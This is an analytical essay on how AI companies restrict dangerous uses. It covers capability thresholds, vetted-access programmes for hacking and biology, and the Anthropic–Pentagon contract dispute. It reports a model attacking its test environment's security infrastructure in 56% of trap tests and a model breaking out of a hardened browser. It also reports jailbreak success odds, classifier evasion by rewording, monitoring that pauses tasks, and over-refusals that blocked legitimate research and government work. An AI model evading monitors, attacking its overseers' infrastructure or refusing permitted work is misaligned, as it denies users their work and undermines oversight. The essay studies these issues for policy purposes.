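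A formal approval process has not made these frameworks stable, though it makes changes easier for outsiders to notice and criticise. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in a single revision. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own since May 2024, and the latest was the only one without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### When a danger needs a threshold

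A usage rule lets a company act after it notices a breach. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much lasting harm has occurred by then:

Lasting harm = breaches before detection × harm per breach × share that nobody can repair

Suppose a company closes an influence campaign's account after 100 posts, each of which does $1,000 of harm, and corrections undo half of that harm. It closes a hacker's account after only two break-ins, but each does $50 million of harm, 90% of it permanent.

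- Influence campaign: 100 × $1,000 × 0.5 = $50,000
- Hacker: 2 × $50 million × 0.9 = $90 million

The company noticed the hacker after far fewer breaches, but the lasting harm is 1,800 times greater. These invented figures illustrate why severity, observability and reversibility should be considered together. Poor monitoring is tolerable if the harm is small and people can undo it, but even excellent monitoring may be too slow when the harm is large and permanent.

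A threshold also has to mark a meaningful change in danger, and whether it can depends on how sharply harm rises with ability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them does. A model that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82% (0.99²⁰). Improving the success rate of each step by a tenth makes the attack nearly seven times as likely to work. If a propaganda message convinces 2% of its readers, the same improvement raises the figure to 2.2%, and no particular level is an obvious place for a threshold.

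Real attacks are less neat, since a hacker can often retry a failed step. Persuasion may also become much more effective at some level of capability that researchers haven't found. For example, talking one official into leaking a secret over several weeks involves steps that depend on each other, as an attack does. Google DeepMind could help answer this by repeating its experiments on successive models and checking whether the effect grows steadily or jumps.

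Hacking also meets the other criteria fairly well. An attack on critical systems could be severe, and nobody can undo a data theft, although defenders can patch the flaw that allowed it. Companies can monitor a model while it attacks a network, but once it has written a working exploit, the attacker can use that exploit elsewhere without the model. On these criteria, hacking deserves a threshold, and Anthropic's omission of it is harder to justify than OpenAI's omission of persuasion. Anthropic could answer that its usage rule applies to every model, including those below a threshold. That is a good reason to have the rule, but a company can also set a threshold for hacking, as OpenAI has.

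Persuasion is harder to judge. People can correct false beliefs, sometimes with the same technology. Fortune cites Cornell and MIT research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But nobody can easily rerun an election. A stolen election might also kill no one and have no obvious dollar cost, so a severity test based on deaths and dollars could exclude it however much it mattered. OpenAI would need to add political harm to its definition to judge persuasion fairly.

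OpenAI's preference for monitoring also depends on noticing campaigns early, but the Iranian operation it exposed in October had been publishing for about fifteen months. The company can see what ChatGPT writes but not who later reads it. If the company keeps and examines records of conversations, monitoring should work better when a chatbot manipulates its own user, because the whole conversation passes through the company's systems.

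Usage rules should therefore be the main restriction on persuasion for now, with regular published tests to check whether that needs to change. A company could run these tests without committing to a threshold.

Nuclear weapons expose a gap in the four criteria. The criteria favour a threshold, because the harm would be severe and permanent and a company might never see its model being used this way. Yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers from its tracked list to its research list in 2025, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and tests whether they do. Google DeepMind kept both dangers under its critical level for weapons.

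A company therefore also has to be able to measure the ability, or find someone who can. OpenAI planned to consult American national security officials about how to assess nuclear risks. That is a sensible way to handle a severe danger that a company can't test alone. Without such help, the company might drop the threshold just because the evidence is secret.

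## Giving vetted users fewer blocks

Under verified access, a company blocks uses based on the dangerous abilities it has measured and relaxes those blocks for users it has vetted. Anthropic was already exempting some users from its real-time classifiers in May 2025. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had standing programmes for vetted users.

### From a capability finding to adjusted safeguards

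The process starts with tests of what the model can do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions when it released the model in June. The link to a threshold is looser for hacking, which Anthropic tests for even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no hacking threshold. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* places the September model in the lower category of hacking risk under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, but Anthropic still blocked several kinds of hacking request.

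Anthropic then builds a classifier by writing rules for which requests to block and which to allow, preparing training data based on those rules, and training a small model to apply them. When the classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model usually takes over (Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology). The user may still get an answer, but from a model that would be less help to an attacker.

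People whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers the hacking blocks can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. Since October the programme has had three tiers, each for a different kind of work.

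| Activity | Usage Policy | Public Claude models | Tier required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing your own code for flaws | Allows it | Available | None |
| Analysing malware or confirming that a flaw is real | Allows it with authorisation | Classifier may block it | Defense Access |
| Attacking your own company's network to test it | Allows it with authorisation | Fable blocks it | Red Team Access |
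| Attacking a power grid's systems to test them | Allows it with authorisation | Fable blocks it | Specialized Access |
| Extortion or denial-of-service attacks | Forbids it | Forbidden | No tier allows it |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must document the company's security programme and its own expertise. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

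Approval relaxes only the hacking safeguards, so a network tester still can't get Fable-level help with virology. The Usage Policy still applies in full. According to Cycode, a security company in the programme, Anthropic never lifts its blocks on activities with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, but it can lift those on dual-use work. The permanent blocks enforce the Usage Policy, while the others exist because of what the model can do.

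Participants must normally let Anthropic keep their data in exchange for fewer blocks. This gives Anthropic more evidence when it looks for misuse afterwards, and people review the flags that its automated systems raise.

### Why a block is not a violation

Anthropic's Usage Policy allows security testing that a system's owner has authorised. Fable still blocks much of it, because a classifier can assess the request but can't check whether the owner authorised the testing. A user can therefore be blocked while obeying every rule, which is why the policy states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

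Biology has the same overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic classifies biology requests as clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign or clearly benign. Fable blocks the clearly harmful and dual-use requests, along with some very likely benign ones that Anthropic calls a safety margin.

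The margin makes it harder to get a harmful request through by disguising it. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and every plainly worded harmful request scores at least 60. A cut-off of 60 would catch them all. If attackers can lower the score by 15 points by carefully rewording their requests, the company needs a cut-off of 45, which also blocks every harmless request that scores between 45 and 59.

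A more accurate classifier reduces the number of harmless requests in that range, but a more dangerous model is a reason to widen it. Anthropic cited Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability when it chose "a wider safety margin" for that model. The blocked range can therefore grow from one model to the next while the list of forbidden uses stays the same. Punishing people whose requests fall in that range would make little sense, because attackers are so rare that most of the people a classifier stops are legitimate users.

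### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November releases as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the Cyber or Life Sciences Verification Program, and individual security researchers can get it through Defense Access.

Anthropic took about five months to reach this arrangement. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic was working on a standard vetting programme but had no clear timeline for it. A jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) then prompted US export controls. On 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5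 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models had returned and that Fable's new classifier blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

In September, Anthropic began letting Fable users search for software flaws, but not write exploits for them. At first, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards in other fields stay in place. If the vaccine researcher from the virus example asks Fable which mutations to expect, Opus 5 will probably answer instead. With approval, the researcher could ask Mythos, but an attacker would have to pass the vetting first.

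Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They get access through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Here Anthropic relies mainly on limiting what the product does instead of vetting each customer's security work.

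### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI based its Critical rating for Astra on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

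The rating required OpenAI to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself, during development as well as before release. To deal with malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made five independent attempts at those odds would still get past the refusals about 36% of the time:

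1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 36%

OpenAI therefore adds classifiers outside the model and looks for signs of abuse across conversations.

To deal with unauthorised actions, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a task automatically. It also set traps in a simulated hacking exercise to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a simulation can't establish what Astra would do on a real network. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release under a framework it was still rewriting.

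OpenAI's release terms on 1 September gave different users different access. The general public would get Astra with strict hacking safeguards. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk would have a broader range of requests refused. A small group of "alpha testers" would get access for advanced security work, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

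OpenAI increases access for vetted accounts and reduces it for suspicious ones. Vetted users must still follow its usage policies, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists malware creation and unauthorised testing among the activities the company still aims to prevent.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards would interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that did not appear related to hacking. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For software that calls Astra through the API, the task stops instead.

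### What the blocks cost

The blocks on Fable 5 were very broad at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic has since reported three reductions:

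- **August, biology:** about 85% fewer fallbacks than at Fable 5's launch.
- **September, hacking:** about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool, than with Fable 5's previous safeguards.
- **November, Fable 5.2:** about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer for hacking and 40% fewer for biology.

If these measurements were directly comparable, the remaining blocks as a share of the original number would be:

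- Hacking: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%
- Biology: 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%

The true shares may differ, because Anthropic measured the reductions in different sets of products. Part of September's reduction also came from a rule change that permitted searches for software flaws, not from improved accuracy. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but its figures do not show what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

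Safeguards can also lower a model's performance on unrelated work. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to hacking safeguards that interfered with tasks involving no hacking. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the fallback model. Handing a request to an older model may therefore reduce one risk while increasing another.

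The amount of extra computation is harder to establish. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards give no figure. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% extra computation covers its monitoring of training and evaluations, so it may not apply to the classifiers that customers encounter.

Defenders have complained about the interruptions. The security researcher Graham Helton used a refusal message as the title of a blog post. Anthropic warns that even approved users may run into blocks while it refines the safeguards. Approval can be quick, however, and AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher who hit a block in the morning and had approval within three hours.

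Biologists have probably lost more. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biologists might be missing results like those from Mythos 5.1. Nearly half of the proteins it designed to bind to 12 chosen targets worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic did not give the success rate for Opus, so it is unclear how much a biologist who has to use Opus loses.

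Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at a Gates Foundation institute, complained that Fable 5 had switched models silently, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

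### Who gets in and who decides

Verified access favours people who belong to established institutions. Individuals can't get beyond Defense Access at Anthropic, however skilled they are. An in-house red team needs evidence such as a security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. OpenAI limits its special access programme for life scientists to "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. It also requires applicants for trusted access in the life sciences to have an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, which an independent biologist can't provide. In cybersecurity, AppSec Santa inferred from the early approvals that Anthropic looked for public work tied to a specific organisation. A newcomer may need the tools to produce that work.

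Anthropic can reply that Defense Access is open to individuals on a paid plan and covers much of what defenders do. A small testing firm can also qualify for Red Team Access without a major accreditation if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. The limits of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access affect large companies more than small ones. These answers are reasonable for most defenders but don't help an independent exploit researcher much. Researchers at institutions have colleagues who may notice misuse and an employer whom the developer can hold responsible, so some preference for institutions is justified.

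A second objection is that a thief who steals a vetted user's credentials also gets access to the vetted user's model. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires keys in Defense Access to expire within seven days, which would have cut off the criminals sooner unless they also stole the replacement key. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys from the tier and require logins that resist phishing.

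These controls are less useful against an approved user who turns to crime. They also can't protect an exploit after it leaves Anthropic's systems. For example, a thief could steal it from an honest tester's laptop.

Monitoring should help catch insiders, but some customers have exemptions. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now use the programme internally without letting Anthropic keep their data. Under a planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects their business secrets, but a vetted company may then be reviewing its own staff.

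The developer also decides what counts as legitimate work. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic might also turn down an organisation at risk of being compelled to share its access, and it was more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions may be sensible, but they require political judgements that a software company has no special authority to make.

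Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. It sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, while other security companies need Anthropic's approval for each product they build through the programme. It is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. That may be a sound precaution, but it also protects Anthropic from some competition.

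Defenders of the programmes can answer that someone has to decide quickly, and that the developer is well placed to see how people use the model. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the vetting to banks' checks on their customers. Banks verify identities, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely. This supports vetting in general, but banks follow rules that legislators wrote and regulators enforce. The US government's role in Specialized Access adds an outside check, though it also gives one country a say over foreign applicants.

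*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who gets access. It argues that existing frameworks and regulations set out what developers must do as capability rises but contain "little about who downstream may obtain that capability". Anthropic's documents largely support this claim. Its framework promises exemptions for trusted users, but the detailed entry conditions are in a help-centre article that the company can rewrite at any time.

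Under the proposal, anyone could use simple systems for learning, even anonymously. More capable systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that became stricter as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and the operator would record what they did. To choose a tier, the independent body would rate a system's capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these ratings indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer could not get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

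This rule would probably put Fable 5.2 in the top tier alongside Mythos 5.2, because they are the same underlying model. An accountant or novelist could then lose access to a model that Anthropic now offers to everyone with only the dangerous uses blocked. The verification programmes restrict access by activity, which preserves far more legitimate use. But they depend on classifiers that attackers may learn to evade, whereas Toh and Jain's rule would keep most of those attackers from using the model at all.

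An independent body could take on a smaller role, setting the entry criteria for verified access and hearing appeals from rejected applicants, while developers continued to build the classifiers and monitor use. That would reduce developers' conflict of interest without taking Fable away from the public.

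## When a government customer rejects a use restriction

The Pentagon had more power to contest Anthropic's terms than a security researcher, who can only complain or buy from someone else. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use. When the company refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

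American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

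That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

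Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The same day, according to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

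So both sides claimed to oppose the same things, at least in public. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic told the magazine that the Pentagon's compromise wording came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

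On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

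### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. Challenges under the first go to a district court, while challenges under the second go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The California district court blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the second law, and in September it upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

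| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law used** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | The same, plus extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
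| **Chance to respond** | Should have come first, as nothing was urgent | Adequate: prompt notice, then a fair opportunity |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The California court read the law before it as aimed at covert sabotage, and arguing openly about contract terms hardly fits that description. The law before the D.C. Circuit is broader, though *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats.

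The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and wording can't explain that disagreement. The California judge relied heavily on the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, not because the company supported AI regulation.

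On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The California ruling lifted the wider bans, which covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

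### May a supplier choose its terms?

Anthropic's argument begins with freedom of contract:

1. A company may decide what it sells and on what terms.
2. A government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.
3. Any penalty beyond not buying therefore needs a separate justification.

The first two premises are widely accepted. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and offered to help it switch. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The California court also said the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor.

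The government's best reply is that declining to buy Claude directly would not keep it out of the Pentagon, because contractors build it into the products they sell there. Excluding Claude from those products is close to declining to buy it. But Hegseth's order also barred contractors from using Claude in their civilian business, which goes well beyond declining to buy it, and the government conceded that he had no statutory basis for that part. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

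### Who decides what the military may do?

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority:

1. Elected officials, acting within the law, decide how the military operates.
2. A contract that forbids a lawful use lets a company overrule them.
3. Suppliers should therefore accept all lawful uses.

Amodei accepts the first premise. The second is weaker, because a restriction on Claude doesn't stop the Pentagon from doing the same thing with another tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The restriction works as a veto only if no other tool is good enough, or if the Pentagon runs into it too late in an operation to switch.

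Michael had some evidence for the second possibility. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's restrictions. That would give a private company a say in particular operations, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's position. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the California court found no sign that anyone had tried to stop the work. Still, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this kind of control creates.

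The argument also depends on the law prohibiting the right uses, and Amodei disputes that it does for surveillance. Under current law, he writes, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If an agency bought a million people's phone locations and had a model list everyone who attended a protest, the purchase might well be lawful, and the Pentagon might not call the analysis surveillance. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide whether the analysis was allowed, whereas Anthropic's contract would probably forbid it.

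Anthropic can reasonably refuse to help with this. But if another supplier agrees, the people in the records would need a law to protect them, because Anthropic's refusal would not.

### Is a supplier that can alter its model a security risk?

The Pentagon's legal case depends on a different argument:

1. A developer can change how the next version of its model behaves, and tests may not reveal the change.
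2. Anthropic objects to some lawful military uses and trains its own values into Claude.
3. The Pentagon therefore can't be sure that Claude will work as intended.

Michael had first made a stronger claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government abandoned that claim in the California case. Anthropic had submitted undisputed evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To update Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use.

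The government's remaining concern was that a future model might have hidden flaws. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this concern applies equally to every supplier. It also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, the risk existed whether or not Anthropic signed, and its refusal can't have created it. That leaves only distrust of Anthropic in particular, which is hard to believe because the government was discussing uses of the Mythos model with the company within weeks.

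The D.C. Circuit relied on a more plausible version of the argument, which does not require sabotage. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges noted that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A refusal caused by training can leave a commander without a needed answer, just as a malicious one would.

The two courts seem to have considered different kinds of restriction. The California court found that the Pentagon's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model. Someone who asked Claude to help run a banned surveillance programme would break the contract, but Claude might still comply. The D.C. Circuit focused on restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, some of which are also in the government version.

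A contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't address the reasonable concern about trained refusals, because a model can still refuse a lawful request after its developer has signed. To fix that, the Pentagon would need a differently trained model and thorough tests on military tasks. In one 2025 incident that the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a solution.

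In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warns that the D.C. Circuit's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). That may be an overstatement, because the law still requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, so the court's reasoning could apply to many suppliers.

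### A restriction that weakens as models improve

Amodei based the weapons restriction largely on unreliability. He wrote that today's best AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. In emails to Michael, he said the proposed limits were based on what Anthropic knew about its models' abilities and failures.

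A restriction justified this way works in the opposite direction to a capability threshold, because the reason for it weakens as models improve. Suppose Anthropic would accept one wrong identification in 10,000. A model that makes 100 in 10,000 is too unreliable, so the restriction applies. If a later model makes only one in 20,000, this reason for the restriction is gone. The same improvement in general ability might also bring the later model over a threshold for biological weapons, and Anthropic would then have to add safeguards in that field.

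However, more capable models are not always more reliable, because reliability depends on judgement as well as skill. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, mostly continued its attack even when researchers gave it clearer evidence that its targets were real. A model like that controlling a weapon could choose the wrong targets and hit them accurately.

Amodei's second reason was that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. This objection would remain even if models improved, although better institutions might resolve it. His main reason for opposing surveillance becomes stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can infer more from scattered records while the law stays the same.

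| Restriction | Reason | As models improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons** | Models make too many mistakes | Weakens |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Oversight and guardrails are missing | Stays until someone builds them |
| **Mass surveillance** | Models might collect more than the user intended | Weakens |
| **Mass surveillance** | AI makes legal data far more revealing | Strengthens until the law changes |

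Amodei's statement gives no error rate or test that would end the weapons restriction. A capability threshold at least has to be described in advance. Without a similar standard, the Pentagon could suspect that Anthropic would keep the restriction however good its models became. Anthropic gave some grounds for that suspicion by also saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A published test would have made the reliability argument more convincing, and would also have committed Anthropic to reconsidering the restriction once a model passed.

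### What capability frameworks say about these uses

Capability frameworks barely cover either use. OpenAI's tracked dangers and Google DeepMind's critical levels include neither conventional autonomous weapons nor state surveillance. Thresholds mostly concern models that would give people a dangerous ability they lack. The Pentagon already has lethal force and the authority to use it, so the dispute was about how an authorised customer would use a model.

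Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings comes closest to covering drones and surveillance, and Anthropic says it may eventually apply to AI deployed within government. But the threshold is meant to prevent global catastrophe, and a drone that kills the wrong person would fall far short of that. A surveillance system that does exactly what its operators want is not misaligned, so the threshold would not cover it either.

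Anthropic's threshold for automated research also covers weapons development. Once a model crosses it, the company recommends that no user, even one backed by the most capable states, become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation could in principle restrict a government customer, but the threshold covers developing weapons, not letting a model fire them.

### Tailored terms for governments

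A clause in the Usage Policy made the Pentagon's looser terms possible. Under it, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate to address the potential harms. Anthropic can therefore serve an intelligence agency without allowing the same uses for everyone else.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page from late 2025, lists what the company considers:

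- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authority
- its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has

The page gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what Anthropic might allow. The bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking would remain. The Pentagon's terms seem to have gone further, since by January they allowed offensive hacking. A reader of the page would hardly have guessed that the exception was so broad, though Anthropic might answer that a lawful military operation is not malicious.

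The page also limited these exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in the Responsible Scaling Policy for models that did not yet need the stronger protections of Level 3. Anthropic was therefore using a finding about a model's capabilities to decide whether its use restrictions could be loosened. This rule was cautious because the company would not relax its terms for its most dangerous models, but it also meant that a government would lose the exception just as the models became more useful to it.

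The current Usage Policy has no such limit in its clause on governments, and the framework no longer builds its recommendations around safety levels. Anthropic can still consider a model's abilities when it judges whether safeguards are adequate.

The clause leaves the final judgement to Anthropic, an arrangement the Pentagon rejected. A contract could reduce the conflict by defining the banned uses precisely and sending disputes to an independent body with security clearance. The Pentagon would then no longer have to ask its supplier for permission, but it might still refuse such a contract because it objected to any outside limit on lawful uses.

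### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order is the best guide to the terms Anthropic's rivals have faced, because it covers every Pentagon contract for AI services. Common Dreams reported that by late February, Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement and Google was close to one. OpenAI announced a deal around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns.

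OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. The California ruling does not describe what the layer did.

Readers can't tell from OpenAI's and Google's public usage policies how their Pentagon terms compare, because both companies allow exceptions. A company could also accept "all lawful uses" and then rely on technical safeguards to block some of them. Anthropic did roughly the opposite, with a written restriction that it could not enforce. By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the Pentagon should worry more about a safeguard that can block a lawful task than about a clause that can't, yet it punished Anthropic, which had the clause.

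If its rivals accept broader terms, Anthropic's refusal mostly changes who supplies the Pentagon. Anthropic uses similar reasoning about capability limits. The version of its framework that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. That same week, the company risked billions of dollars to keep its unilateral restrictions on use.

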